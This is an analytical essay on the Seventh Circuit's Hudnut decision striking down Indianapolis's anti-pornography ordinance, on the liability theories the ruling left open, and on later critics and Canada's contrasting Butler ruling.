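He then used the concession against the city. If pornography does all this harm by changing how men see women, he reasoned, the harm only shows how powerful it is as speech. The city had tried to prove that pornography was too dangerous to count as speech, but its evidence showed that pornography influenced men by communicating with them. More evidence of the same kind would not have helped, because even a perfect study showing that such films made men despise women would have shown that the films conveyed contempt effectively.

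Footnote 2 of the opinion makes clear that this passage is not a judicial finding that pornography causes rape, though people sometimes read it as one. Easterbrook wrote in the footnote that the social science studies were conflicting and very difficult to interpret. He noted that several psychologists had found that people who see violent, sexually explicit films tend to have more violent thoughts, but he asked how often those thoughts lead to actual violence. National commissions in the United States, Britain and Canada had been unable to demonstrate a direct link between obscenity and rape or exhibitionism.

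He explained that the court used "accept" to mean only that some evidence supported the council's view, that this evidence was consistent with much human experience, and that judges must let legislatures resolve such disputed empirical questions. He cited *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), in which Supreme Court justices had left legislatures to resolve the dispute over whether the death penalty deters crime. The court was deferring to the council and had not examined the research and concluded that the council was right.

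### Mental intermediation

Easterbrook connected the concession to the result by writing that all of pornography's unhappy effects depend on "mental intermediation." He did not define the phrase, but the idea is that the speech, unlike a punch, does harm only by changing what its audience thinks. For example, a man watches a film, comes to see women differently, and treats a woman worse as a result.

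He supported the point with comparisons. Hitler's speeches affected how some Germans saw Jews. American efforts to suppress communist speech rested on the belief that making communism publicly acceptable would make totalitarian government more likely. Religions shape ways of life, including relations between the sexes. Many people blame television for laziness and violence. Under President John Adams, Congress passed the Alien and Sedition Acts partly because its members believed that disrespect for government leads to social collapse, and the history of many countries gives that belief some support. In the United States, however, the government may punish criticism of itself on that ground only if the danger is grave and imminent.

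The court reasoned that if the harm speech causes by influencing how people think were enough to justify a ban, government could ban nearly any influential speech. It would then control every institution of culture and decide "which thoughts are good for us."

The city could reply that sex is different from political speech. A viewer can reject what a politician says, but people don't reason their way to arousal, so a film that links arousal with women's pain may influence him without engaging his judgment at all. Easterbrook conceded that sexual responses are often unthinking and that the association might therefore have a substantial effect. But he said that almost all culture provokes unconscious responses. Religious ceremonies condition their participants, and a teacher may convey more by leaving a subject out than by any argument. He wrote that it "would be the end of freedom of speech"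 if conditioning were enough to permit regulation.

This reply shows that conditioning is common, but not that all conditioning is equally strong. Sexual conditioning might be much more powerful than the effect of a television script. That would not undermine Easterbrook's position, which is that officials should not decide which unconscious influences are healthy, even if some of them do great damage.

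Mental intermediation cannot be a complete test of what the First Amendment protects, because some unprotected speech also does harm by changing what people think. A false accusation of theft does this, and the court accepted in the same opinion that libel victims can sue. Incitement also works through the minds of the crowd. But libel requires a false statement about a particular person and incitement requires imminent lawless action, while a trafficking complaint under the ordinance required neither.

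### Harm to the performers

The claim that pornography is itself an injury could also be about the women in the pictures. Indianapolis emphasized the harm they could suffer, and the record included depictions of sexual torture and of women penetrated with red-hot irons.

Easterbrook answered that concern about injury to performers could not explain why the ordinance also covered written works. It also did not explain the focus on subordination, since a performer can be physically injured while making a film that portrays women as equals. A state may outlaw injuring people to make a film, whatever the film's message.

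Easterbrook also distinguished between an image of pain and pain itself, writing that "a book about slavery is not itself slavery." In Brian De Palma's *Body Double*, an intruder kills a woman with a drill after she has undressed, but no one believes the actress died. No one thinks Jane Fonda was tortured during the making of *Barbarella*. In *Carnal Knowledge*, which the Supreme Court had held to be protected speech, a woman grovels to satisfy a man played by Jack Nicholson, but no one believes the actress was really submitting to him.

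These examples are persuasive about staged scenes, but they do not address Linda Boreman's account of *Deep Throat*, in which the coercion was real and the film showed her appearing to consent. Easterbrook discussed coerced performances separately, in a final part of the opinion on what a differently written law might do.

### Three attempts to find an exception

The city also argued that pornography fell outside the normal rules for protected speech, first because nobody can effectively answer it. A familiar defense of free speech is that truth will win in an open "marketplace of ideas," so the remedy for bad speech is more speech. The city reasoned that this market fails for pornography, because nobody can rebut a film that works by arousing its viewers, and that the government should therefore be able to step in.

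Easterbrook agreed that truth generally prevails, but he said the Constitution does not make free speech conditional on that. A government that may restrict speech because truth has not yet prevailed must have the power to declare what is true, and a government with that power has no reason to wait for open debate to fail. Supporters of minor candidates may lose every election because few people agree with them, but that does not mean freedom of speech has failed.

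He added that the Supreme Court had often protected speech that was hard to answer. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Court struck down a ban on election-day editorials, although the state had passed the ban because such editorials came too late for a reply. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it rejected spending limits meant to make it easier for one person to answer another.

Indianapolis next argued that pornography was "low value" speech. Courts have allowed special regulation of some speech that is far removed from politics, such as vulgar language on the radio. But those cases did not let the government choose between viewpoints, as Easterbrook's example of Republicans and Democrats showed. And the city wanted to restrict pornography because it believed that pornography shaped politics and social relations "on a grand scale," including attitudes in the legislature, so it could not claim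 that the same speech was too remote from public affairs to deserve full protection. The drafters had also declined to exempt works of serious value, so the ordinance covered great works along with worthless ones.

The remaining argument was group libel, the idea that a state may punish speech that defames a whole race, religion or other group. The Supreme Court had upheld such a law in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952). Easterbrook rejected the argument in a footnote. The Seventh Circuit had already concluded that later decisions, including *Sullivan*, had so undermined *Beauharnais* that courts could no longer rely on it. Even if that conclusion was wrong, he wrote, *Beauharnais* covered only works that were insults for their own sake. The film *Swept Away*, for example, used explicit sex and a woman's pleasure in rape to make a political statement. It could count as pornography under the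 ordinance without being a slur on women.

Easterbrook ended this part of the opinion by arguing, much as Barker had, that free speech has on balance helped people who want change, and that governments that want to prevent change begin by restricting speech. Indianapolis itself described pornography as part of a culture of power. People who want to challenge such a culture need a strong right to speak, and a city council with authority to suppress harmful views could use that authority against them.

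### What the judges left undecided

The court held that the ordinance's definition of "pornography" was unconstitutional. All four claims depended on that definition, so the court struck them all down. It thought a legislature might be able to rewrite parts of the claims other than trafficking, but it would not do so itself.

Easterbrook's opinion for the Seventh Circuit neither approved nor rejected Barker's rulings on vagueness and prior restraint. Several outside groups had argued that the ordinance was itself a form of sex discrimination, and the court did not decide that question either.

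Judge Swygert agreed that the ordinance violated the First Amendment and joined most of the reasoning. But he objected to what he called "questionable and broad assertions" about how teachings and beliefs condition human behavior. He wrote that the court did not need them because the ordinance would be unconstitutional even if the city was right about conditioning. His colleagues said they accepted the harm, while he would have only assumed it for the sake of argument. Only two of the three judges therefore supported the most quoted concession in *Hudnut*, and the result did not depend on it.

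Swygert also called ripeness and abstention "pseudo-issues" because neither side had raised them on appeal. He refused to join the advice about what kind of ordinance might be constitutional because he thought giving it was not the court's job.

### The Supreme Court's one-paragraph order

The Seventh Circuit refused to rehear the case in September 1985, and Indianapolis appealed to the Supreme Court. The justices turn down most requests for review, but they had to rule on this one because, at the time, a city that lost such a case in a federal appeals court had a right to appeal. They could, however, rule without hearing argument.

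The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment against the ordinance on February 24, 1986, but accounts of the vote conflict. The Encyclopedia of Indianapolis calls the decision unanimous, while The Harvard Crimson's *Court Strikes Down Anti-Porn Statute* reported a 6–3 vote. The Court's official journal, *October Term, 1985* (1986), records the affirmance and notes that Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices William Rehnquist and Sandra Day O'Connor would have set the case for oral argument.

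Calling the decision "unanimous" is therefore wrong, but "6 to 3" can also mislead. The three justices wanted to hear the case, and the journal does not record that any of them thought the ordinance was constitutional. The Harvard Crimson noted that a full hearing requires four votes, so they were one short.

The Court's order ended the Indianapolis case but gave no reasons, so it does not show whether the justices agreed with Easterbrook's argument or only with his result. The booksellers' lead lawyer, Michael Bamberger, nevertheless said in a Media Coalition press release (1986) that the Court had "removed any doubt" that this type of law was unconstitutional.

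### The holding in steps

The Seventh Circuit's reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. The government may not restrict speech because of the viewpoint it expresses.
2. The ordinance made sexually explicit speech lawful or unlawful according to how it portrayed women. Portraying them as equals was lawful, and portraying them as subordinate in any of the listed ways was not.
3. The ordinance's definition of pornography therefore discriminated by viewpoint.
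4. Even if such speech leads to discrimination and violence, it does so by changing what its audience thinks. Harm of that kind does not turn the speech into unprotected conduct.
5. The definition was not limited to obscenity, and neither the low-value cases nor the group libel precedent allowed the city to favor one view of women over another.
6. The definition was therefore unconstitutional. All four wrongs depended on it, and the court could not save any of them without rewriting the ordinance, so the whole scheme fell.

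## What kinds of liability did the decision leave open?

The ordinance contained a severability clause, under which courts should keep any valid parts of the law, and Indianapolis asked the Seventh Circuit to do so. In Part IV of the opinion, Easterbrook explained why he could save nothing. The trafficking claim failed because it concerned only the making and selling of material that met the ordinance's definition of pornography. But each of the other claims involved a further wrong, done to a coerced performer, an unwilling viewer or the victim of an attack. He thought a differently written law might help these people, and he outlined what it could and could not do.

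### Coercion

Easterbrook wrote that a state may "without question" forbid people to use fraud, trickery or force to make someone perform in any film, pornographic or not. Relying on *Ferber*, the child pornography case, he added that the state may also be able to restrict a film made this way, because a producer who cannot sell it has less reason to coerce anyone into making it.

He illustrated the point with the example of a prominent politician forced at gunpoint to endorse a candidate on film. He thought a state could forbid the commercial sale of the film, although political endorsements are normally among the most strongly protected kinds of speech. The ban would depend on the coercion rather than the message, so it would apply whichever candidate the politician named.

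Easterbrook compared this to existing law, under which a court can order someone not to publish a stolen trade secret and can award damages against someone who publishes copyrighted work without permission. He cited *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which the Supreme Court had just ruled against a magazine that printed unauthorized excerpts from a former president's memoirs. A judge can decide such cases without asking whether the material is good for its readers. The owner's loss also does not depend on readers changing their minds, so these claims avoid the problem of mental intermediation.

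The ordinance's coercion claim was not neutral in this way, because it applied only if the film was "pornography." If a producer forced a woman to perform in a film that portrayed her and her partner as equals, she would have had no claim. Easterbrook suggested that a legislature could substitute a phrase like "any film containing explicit sex." That phrase still singles out a subject, so he evidently thought a coercion law could be limited to sexual films if it ignored what they implied about women. Under such a law, a performer with a claim like Linda Boreman's would have to prove the coercion, but not that the film was degrading.

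Judge Easterbrook did not say whether a shop would have to know that a performer had been coerced before it owed damages. He also did not discuss how far a legislature could go in preventing defendants from relying on a signed contract or proof of payment, as Indianapolis had tried to do.

### Forcing

The claim for forcing pornography on a person seemed harder to repair. Neutral wording would not have been enough, because the government generally may not shield the public from sexual material. Easterbrook cited *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on showing nudity on drive-in screens visible from the street.

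*Rowan v. Post Office* (1970) offered a better model. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them sexual mail, and the householder alone decided what was objectionable. But in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983), the Court ruled against the government when it tried to ban unsolicited mail advertisements for contraceptives whether or not the recipient objected.

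A valid law would therefore need a definition of "forcing" that left this choice to the recipient. Such a law might cover a man who keeps sending explicit pictures to a colleague after she has told him to stop. It would be hard to apply to a teacher who assigns an explicit text for translation, since Easterbrook thought giving students the text might be protected speech.

### Assault

The First Amendment "does not prohibit redress of all injuries caused by speech," Easterbrook wrote. People can sue for libel, and he had no doubt that the victim of a mob could sue too. If the crowd at the Klan rally in *Brandenburg* had immediately burned down a nearby Black person's house, the owner could have recovered damages from the speaker who had worked them up.

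He took another example from *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), which concerned a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. Charles Evers, one of its leaders, had made veiled threats against people who broke the boycott. If the threats had been plainer and had led directly to an assault on a shopper, both the shopper and the merchant could have recovered damages from Evers.

Easterbrook set two minimum conditions for such suits. The harm must flow directly from the speech, and there must be "an element of intent" on the speaker's part. The intent condition is imprecise because he attributed it to both *Sullivan* and *Brandenburg*, which require different states of mind. A newspaper can be liable under *Sullivan* for recklessly disregarding the truth, while *Brandenburg* requires a speaker who aims to produce lawless action. The ordinance met neither standard, since a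 maker or seller could owe damages without meaning or expecting anyone to get hurt.

Easterbrook nevertheless thought a state court might conceivably save such a claim by reading "directly caused by specific pornography" very strictly, but he was not optimistic. He pointed out that other speech can also lead to harm, since a chemist's work may help someone build a bomb and a political theorist's papers may start a movement that ends in riots. Without narrow limits, he warned, the remedy could do more damage to free speech than "all the libel judgments in history." Those limits might be so strict that no plaintiff could win.

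### Advice the court did not have to give

The court could not have saved part of the ordinance by crossing out words, as courts sometimes do, because all three claims needed some term in place of "pornography," and judges would have had to choose it. Indianapolis might have wanted a law that covered injuries caused by any kind of speech, as libel law does, or it might have preferred no ordinance to one that could not focus on the harm it cared about. Any repair would have been "nothing but a blind guess," Easterbrook wrote, and rewriting the law was the city's job.

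The city had asked whether any part of the ordinance could survive, and Judge Swygert thought his colleagues should have stopped after answering no. He called their statements about which provisions might be constitutional "merely advisory."

He was largely right about their legal status. Lawyers call such remarks dicta, and later courts need not follow them because the result would have been the same without them. Only two judges joined them, and the Supreme Court gave them no extra authority when it affirmed the judgment without giving reasons.

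But the majority could hardly explain why deleting words would not save the ordinance without saying what was wrong with each claim. Much of its advice also came from Supreme Court decisions that bind lower courts whatever the status of Part IV. The gunpoint example has weaker support, since Easterbrook cited no case that had decided a similar question. A legislature that wants to ban the sale of coerced films therefore has less to rely on than one that wants to punish the coercion.

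### Suits over copied violence

The possible claim for assault was the least certain, but courts had already heard similar suits against television companies. Easterbrook cited *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System*, a 1979 decision of the federal district court in southern Florida, as a case in which the plaintiff could not show a direct enough connection between the broadcasts and the harm. Ronny Zamora had shot and killed his 83-year-old neighbor in Miami Beach. He and his parents sued the three national networks, alleging that years of violent programs had addicted him to television violence and desensitized him to it.

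The plaintiffs named no program that had led to the killing, and they did not say that the killer had watched one network more than another. The judge dismissed the suit because the networks did not owe the duty the plaintiffs claimed and the complaint showed no adequate causal link. He added that liability would violate the First Amendment, since broadcasters would not know what to leave out and even *Hamlet* would be risky to air.

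In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a California Court of Appeal case, the plaintiff attributed her assault to a single television scene. In September 1974 NBC broadcast *Born Innocent*, a film in which girls in a state-run home sexually assault another girl with the handle of a plunger. Four days later, minors at a San Francisco beach assaulted the plaintiff, who was nine, in a similar way with a bottle. She alleged that they had watched and discussed the scene and decided to imitate it. She also offered to show that NBC knew of studies on child violence and should have foreseen the danger.

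She lost, although it would be hard to find a better example of an attack "directly caused" by a specific work. Her lawyer told the jury that he would prove negligence, not incitement, so the trial judge ended the case. The California Court of Appeal affirmed. It reasoned that if networks had to pay for every imitation they should have foreseen, they would avoid controversial material, and adults might be able to watch only what was fit for children. The court also refused to allow liability for fiction alone, because the line between fiction and news was too blurred and children can imitate what they see in either.

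She had relied on *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which the California Supreme Court upheld a $300,000 verdict against a radio station and a driver. The station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach an announced location, and two teenagers racing there had killed another motorist. The California Court of Appeal distinguished that case because NBC had not urged anyone to act, as the station had when it told its listeners to hurry.

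The Fifth Circuit considered a suit against a pornographic magazine in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987). Fourteen-year-old Troy D. had died attempting autoerotic asphyxia, an often fatal sexual practice, and a copy of *Hustler* lay near his body, open to an article about it. The article warned at least ten times that the practice was dangerous. A jury nevertheless found that the article had incited him and awarded $169,000 to his mother and $13,000 to the friend who had found him.

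The Fifth Circuit reversed. It accepted that Troy had read the article just before he died, but held that no fair reading could make the article advocacy of the practice, let alone incitement. The judges doubted that a magazine article like this one could ever count as incitement, since the doctrine seemed to come from concern about crowds. They also refused to apply a less protective test to speech that is not political. If negligently spreading a dangerous idea were enough for liability, a publisher could be liable for an article about hang-gliding.

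Judge Edith Jones agreed that the award could not stand, but only because the plaintiffs had not appealed the dismissal of their other claims, such as negligence. She objected that the majority's reasoning seemed to prevent any state from making pornographers pay for harm they directly cause. People buy *Hustler* for its physical effects, she wrote, much as they buy tobacco or alcohol, so it deserves less protection than speech that conveys ideas. She added that publishers could insure against such damages and that the article had led to only one lawsuit.

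Her view resembles the city's argument about conditioning, but it fits this case poorly. Whatever readers wanted from the rest of the magazine, this article gave them information, including details adapted from a psychiatrist's article in a professional journal. If the article caused Troy's death, its information probably mattered more than any sexual arousal it produced.

### The suit that survived

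In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired Perry because he expected to receive about $2 million from the boy's trust. More than a year before the murders, Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from a mail-order publisher called Paladin. He followed many of its instructions, from how to find a client to how to conceal the crime. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

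The trial judge dismissed the suit because he thought the book taught murder without inciting it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit reversed. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract teaching about whether violence is justified, but not detailed instructions that a publisher provides to help people commit murder. Courts had long punished people who used words to help others commit crimes, including speakers who taught audiences how to file false tax returns. Because the claim rested on assistance rather than advocacy, the families did not have to show that the book urged imminent violence.

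The case depended heavily on Paladin's intent. For its summary judgment motion, the company conceded that it meant to attract criminals and intended them to use the book to plan murders. It had not known of Perry's plan. The Fourth Circuit said that the First Amendment might bar liability if a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone would misuse its information. The court also expected suits over copycat violence to keep failing, because filmmakers and broadcasters almost never intend to help anyone commit a crime.

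The families had won only the right to a trial. Paladin settled in May 1999, days before the trial was due to begin, so no jury decided whether the company actually had the intent it had conceded. The Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of 'Hit Man' Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying* reported a multimillion-dollar payment, donations to two charities and the withdrawal of the book. Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999) put the rumored amount at about $5 million and reported that Paladin blamed its insurer for refusing to risk a trial.

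Some lawyers feared that plaintiffs would use *Rice* against ordinary entertainment. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Louisiana appeals court cited it in 1998 when it let a suit proceed against Oliver Stone, the director of *Natural Born Killers*. A young couple who had shot a store clerk said they had modeled themselves on the film's killers. The Louisiana courts eventually dismissed the suit.

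*Rice* differed from *Olivia N.* because Paladin had conceded that it meant to help murderers, and its book gave them practical instructions. The link between the speech and the crime did not distinguish the cases, since the children in *Olivia N.* had allegedly copied a scene within days. A pornographer who wanted only to arouse customers would be in much the same position as NBC, even if a customer copied a film exactly. Someone who sold a guide to committing rape, and intended buyers to use it, would be more like Paladin. But that guide could be unlawful even if it was not sexually explicit, so the plaintiff would not need the Indianapolis definition of pornography.

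### Bellingham and Congress

Supporters of the ordinance kept trying to pass it elsewhere. Voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected a version in 1985 by 58 to 42 percent, but voters in Bellingham, Washington, approved one in 1988. According to Media Coalition, Bellingham conceded that its ordinance was unconstitutional, and a women's civil rights group stepped in to defend it.

Judge Carolyn Dimmick ruled against the ordinance on February 9, 1989. She held that the Supreme Court's affirmance in *Hudnut* bound her because the Indianapolis ordinance was virtually identical to the one before her. Lower courts must reach the same result on the same question even when the Supreme Court affirms without giving reasons.

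The Bellingham ordinance had added a claim for the unauthorized use of a person's name, image or recognizable likeness in pornography. The claim was promising because it protected an identifiable person and did not depend on how viewers behaved. Later laws on nonconsensual intimate imagery protect people in a similar position. But the drafters tied the new claim to the old definition of pornography, so a woman whose face had been added to a sexual film would have had no claim if the film portrayed women as equals.

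Senator Mitch McConnell introduced the Pornography Victims' Compensation bill in 1989 and a revised version in 1991. The bill would have let victims of sexual crimes sue the makers and sellers of material that had helped cause the crime. The 1991 version covered only obscenity and child pornography, so it largely avoided the charge of viewpoint discrimination. But booksellers cannot always tell which works a jury will find obscene, and the threat of large damages could have led them to drop lawful ones. A Senate committee approved the bill in 1992, but Congress never passed it.

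### What a valid law would have to do

Easterbrook did not draw up a list of criteria, but his advice and the suits over copied violence suggest several. A law could meet all of them and still fail. For example, a law about sexually explicit films is content-based even if it ignores viewpoint, so it might have to pass strict scrutiny. It could also be too vague. With those limits in mind, a law that makes people pay for harm connected with sexual material should meet these criteria:

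1. It applies regardless of what the material implies about women, men or sex.
2. It targets a wrong other than changing what an audience thinks, such as coercing a performer or helping someone commit a crime.
3. If it restricts distribution because of how someone made a work, it covers only works made through that wrong.
4. If it protects unwilling viewers, it lets them decide what to refuse and does not give that choice to officials.
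5. If it compensates victims of an attack, it requires proof that the harm flowed directly from particular speech.
6. It also requires proof of the speaker's intent in such cases. Negligence is not enough, and even knowing that someone might misuse the material may not be.
7. Its valid claims can stand without any definition that a court might strike down.

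## Has the decision held up against its critics and later cases?

The rule that decided *Hudnut*, that government may not favor one view of women over another, is stronger now than in 1985. In March 2026 the Supreme Court applied the rule against viewpoint discrimination in *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one. Easterbrook's critics found some weaknesses in his reasoning but have had little success in American courts. Canada's highest court came close to adopting their position.

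### Speech as an act

MacKinnon answered the courts in *Only Words* (1993). Easterbrook had reasoned that pornography does harm only by changing what viewers think. MacKinnon replied that people often act by speaking. An employer fires someone by telling him he is fired, and a shop turns Black customers away by hanging up a "whites only" sign. The law treats the sign as discrimination even if it also expresses an opinion about race. She thought the law should treat pornography the same way.

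She also thought the courts had neglected the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises everyone the equal protection of the laws. In her view, this made equality a constitutional interest too, not just a policy Indianapolis preferred. Urofsky (2006), in *The Bull by the Horns*, quotes her as writing that the law of equality and the law of free speech are "on a collision course."

The equality argument is weakened by the fact that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains only governments. It forbids Indianapolis, but not a film company, to discriminate against women, so it cannot directly conflict with the company's right to speak. Barker weighed the city's own interest in equality and found it insufficient. MacKinnon could answer that a government that protects pornographers and leaves women to bear the harm has already taken a side, but American courts have generally not accepted that this kind of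 inaction denies equal protection.

The argument that speech can be an act is harder to dismiss. A "whites only" sign is unlawful because it carries out a refusal of service, which the law forbids whether or not it is written down. A newspaper column urging shops to exclude Black customers does not itself refuse anyone service, and the First Amendment protects it. MacKinnon needed to show that a pornographic film is more like the sign than the column.

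In "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts" (1993), the philosopher Rae Langton argued that pornography might itself subordinate women, by ranking them as inferior and making violence against them legitimate. She drew on J. L. Austin's theory that a speaker does several things at once. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, the words have a meaning and have effects, such as making the guests cry, but saying them also marries the couple. Austin called this third thing the illocutionary act. Easterbrook had dealt only with meaning and effects, and Langton argued that pornography's subordination of women might be illocutionary. She compared it to a legislator in apartheid South Africa declaring that Black people may not vote, which itself takes away their vote rather than merely encouraging others to do so.

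But the legislator can do this only because he has authority. If a man at a bus stop says the same words, nobody loses a vote. Langton thought pornography might have authority over viewers who learn about sex from it, but that this was partly a factual question. Critics replied that parents, schools and churches also tell young men about sex, and mostly condemn pornography. Also, if "authority" means only that viewers believe what they see, the harm again depends on what viewers think, and Easterbrook's argument applies.

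Langton also argued that pornography can silence women. An actor on stage who sees a real fire and shouts a warning has said the right words, but he fails to warn anyone if the audience takes them for part of the play. If pornography teaches men that "no" is part of the performance, she argued, a woman's "no" may likewise fail to count as a refusal. The First Amendment would then support arguments on both sides, because the pornographer's speech would be disabling hers.

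Another philosopher, Daniel Jacobson, objected that if the woman has not refused, the man seems not to have raped her. Langton and Jennifer Hornsby answered this well by pointing out that rape is sex without consent, and a failed refusal is not consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the more serious objection that freedom of speech cannot include a right to have other people understand and respect what one says. Ridicule probably discourages some people who think the earth is flat from speaking, but it does not violate their rights.

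Dworkin's example does not quite match Langton's. The flat-earther's audience understands him and disagrees, while the woman's hearer does not recognize that she is refusing. Even so, Langton's argument supports a law only if pornography makes men unable to recognize a refusal, which philosophy alone cannot establish.

### Low-value speech

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, defended regulating pornography without asking courts to give up their existing rules. In *Pornography and the First Amendment* (1986), he proposed that a state could regulate sexually explicit material that depicts women as enjoying or deserving physical abuse and whose purpose and effect are sexual arousal. One of his examples was a *Hustler* item showing a naked woman strapped to the top of a car, with a caption about hunters who planned to have her "stuffed and mounted."

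This definition is narrower than the Indianapolis one. It leaves out material that merely shows women in submissive poses, along with the many films and novels in which a woman first resists a sexual assault, then gives in. Sunstein considered such stories harmful but thought the First Amendment should protect many popular works that mix eroticism with domination. He also declined to endorse the details of any existing ordinance. A court could therefore agree with much of his argument and still strike down the ordinance as too broad.

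He argued that pornography, so defined, is low-value speech, which government may restrict on a weaker showing of harm than it would need for political speech. One of his reasons was that pornography appeals to viewers' arousal rather than their understanding. Chevigny (1989), in *Pornography and Cognition*, replied that it does appeal to the understanding and tries to persuade, so it deserves full protection.

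Sunstein's own account of pornography's harms supports Chevigny here, because it includes social conditioning that fosters discrimination. A film that teaches men that women enjoy rape conveys a message about women, and it is hard to see how else it could foster discrimination. But this does not show that the message entitles pornography to full protection, since obscene films can also have messages and the law does not protect them.

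Sunstein's case for protecting performers was more cautious. He acknowledged that many women take part in pornography voluntarily, in the ordinary legal sense, so the reasoning for a total ban on child pornography does not automatically apply. He wrote that a ban on the films would be justified only if abuse was widespread and removing the profit was the only way to control it. He thought the abuse appeared widespread, but his evidence was mostly testimony to a federal commission, which can show that abuse happens but is weak evidence of how often.

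### Can a law target harm and not viewpoint?

Even low-value speech normally gets some protection against viewpoint discrimination, so Sunstein also had to answer Easterbrook's main objection. He argued that a law against pornography responds to the harm pornography causes, not the viewpoint it expresses.

Geoffrey Stone, a colleague of his at Chicago, disagreed in *Anti-Pornography Legislation as Viewpoint-Discrimination* (1986). Elena Kagan, then a professor at the same school and now a Supreme Court justice, developed Stone's point in *Regulation of Hate Speech and Pornography After R.A.V.* (1993), using some of his examples. She compared a ban on explicit material "approving" the subordination of women with a ban on explicit material "causing" it. The two bans cover the same films if approving of subordination is what causes it, even though the first seems to target a viewpoint and the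 second a harm. In the same way, a law against speech that might cause people to resist the draft is in practice a law against criticizing the draft.

Kagan argued that treating both laws as neutral because both are based on harm would permit almost any censorship, since governments rarely suppress views they consider harmless. For example, a state that regards abortion as an injury could ban abortion counseling on the ground that it leads to more abortions.

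In all these examples, the speech does harm by convincing someone. Stone and Kagan's argument is much weaker when the harm does not depend on the message. If a man secretly films his neighbor undressing and sells the film, she suffers the same invasion of privacy whether the film flatters her, mocks her or has no point of view. A law against selling it would not be a disguised law against an opinion. Their argument is compatible with laws against such harms and with Easterbrook's distinction between harm that depends on what an audience thinks and harm that does not.

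MacKinnon objected more radically that nobody can identify viewpoint discrimination neutrally. Kagan rejected that conclusion but found one part of the argument "extremely potent": judges are least likely to notice that a law favors a viewpoint when they share it. Obscenity law arguably favors conventional sexual morality, yet courts do not treat it as viewpoint discrimination. Kagan also cited *Posadas de Puerto Rico Associates v. Tourism Co.* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on casino advertising although the law left people free to discourage gambling.

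These cases suggest that courts apply the rule unevenly, but that does not settle how they should have ruled on the Indianapolis ordinance, since a judge troubled by the inconsistency could just as well start striking down obscenity laws. Kagan advised people who wanted to reduce the harm to look for laws that do not depend on viewpoint, and to ask for exceptions only in carefully limited cases.

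### The feminist case against the ordinance

Feminists filed briefs on both sides in the Seventh Circuit. Andrea Dworkin supported the ordinance. Nan Hunter and Sylvia Law opposed it in a brief for the Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce, a group formed to fight such laws. Baranetsky explains that MacKinnon and Dworkin believed pornography silenced women and so kept them unequal, while their opponents believed sexual speech could help women become equal by letting them explore their own fantasies.

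The Taskforce's brief argued that the ordinance would revive the old stereotype that men want sex and women need protection from it. Judges would have to decide which sexual scenes were "degrading," and would probably rely on conventional ideas about how women should behave. Lesbian writers and women who wrote frankly about submission would be obvious targets. The brief also objected that by disregarding a performer's signed contract, the ordinance treated women like children who cannot make binding agreements.

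The last objection is somewhat unfair to the drafters, since a performer who had signed a contract still had to prove coercion. The worry about who would interpret "degrading" is stronger, because the council left the ordinance's central terms undefined.

Nadine Strossen, then president of the American Civil Liberties Union, gave the best-known version of this argument in *A Feminist Critique of "The" Feminist Critique of Pornography* (1993) and in a later book. Urofsky recounts some of her examples. The University of Nebraska ordered a graduate student to remove from his desk a photograph of his wife in a bathing suit. Pennsylvania State University took a reproduction of Goya's *The Naked Maja* out of a classroom after an English professor complained that it embarrassed her.

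Neither case involved a pornography ordinance. They show how readily an institution will remove a picture to avoid a complaint, but not how a court would have read the Indianapolis definition. Urofsky largely agrees with Strossen but thinks she does not fully answer the argument about women forced to perform, though she points out that existing laws already forbid such coercion. Urofsky goes too far when he writes that there is no empirical evidence that pornography affects how men treat women. Donnerstein's experiments are at least some evidence, although they do not show that films cause rape.

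Greenberg and Tobiason, in *The New Legal Puritanism of Catharine MacKinnon* (1993), credited MacKinnon with moving the debate from taste and morality to specific harms. But they rejected her accounts of causation and consent, and thought her approach would endanger large areas of art and literature.

That change of subject also posed a problem for Ronald Dworkin. In the early 1980s he had defended a right to "moral independence," under which a government may not restrict people's liberty merely because others consider their way of life base. This is a good response to someone who finds pornography disgusting, but it doesn't address a woman's claim that pornography injured her. When he reviewed *Only Words* in 1993, he therefore disputed the evidence of harm and challenged MacKinnon's idea of equality. He argued that equality includes letting everyone try to influence the moral environment,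 even people with contemptible opinions. If liberty and equality really did conflict, he thought liberty should prevail.

### Canada's opposite answer

In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a criminal obscenity law largely because of the harm that some pornography may do to women. Donald Butler ran a shop in Winnipeg that sold and rented hard-core videos. The law he was prosecuted under covered material whose dominant characteristic was the "undue exploitation of sex." A feminist legal group, the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, intervened to defend the law, and MacKinnon helped with the group's brief.

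The court sorted explicit material into three kinds. Sex combined with violence would almost always count as undue exploitation. Degrading or dehumanizing sex would count if it created a substantial risk of harm, meaning that it might predispose people to act antisocially, for example by mistreating women. Other explicit sex was generally lawful unless the makers had used children. Unlike the Indianapolis ordinance, the Canadian law protected work with a serious artistic purpose.

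The Canadian judges had no better proof of harm than Indianapolis did. They acknowledged that a direct causal link might be difficult to establish and held that Parliament needed only a reasonable basis for its concern. Easterbrook had similarly deferred to the city council. The courts reached opposite results mainly because Canada's Charter of Rights expressly allows reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them in a free and democratic society. The Canadian judges agreed that the law restricted expression and then balanced the restriction against the harm, which Easterbrook had refused to do.

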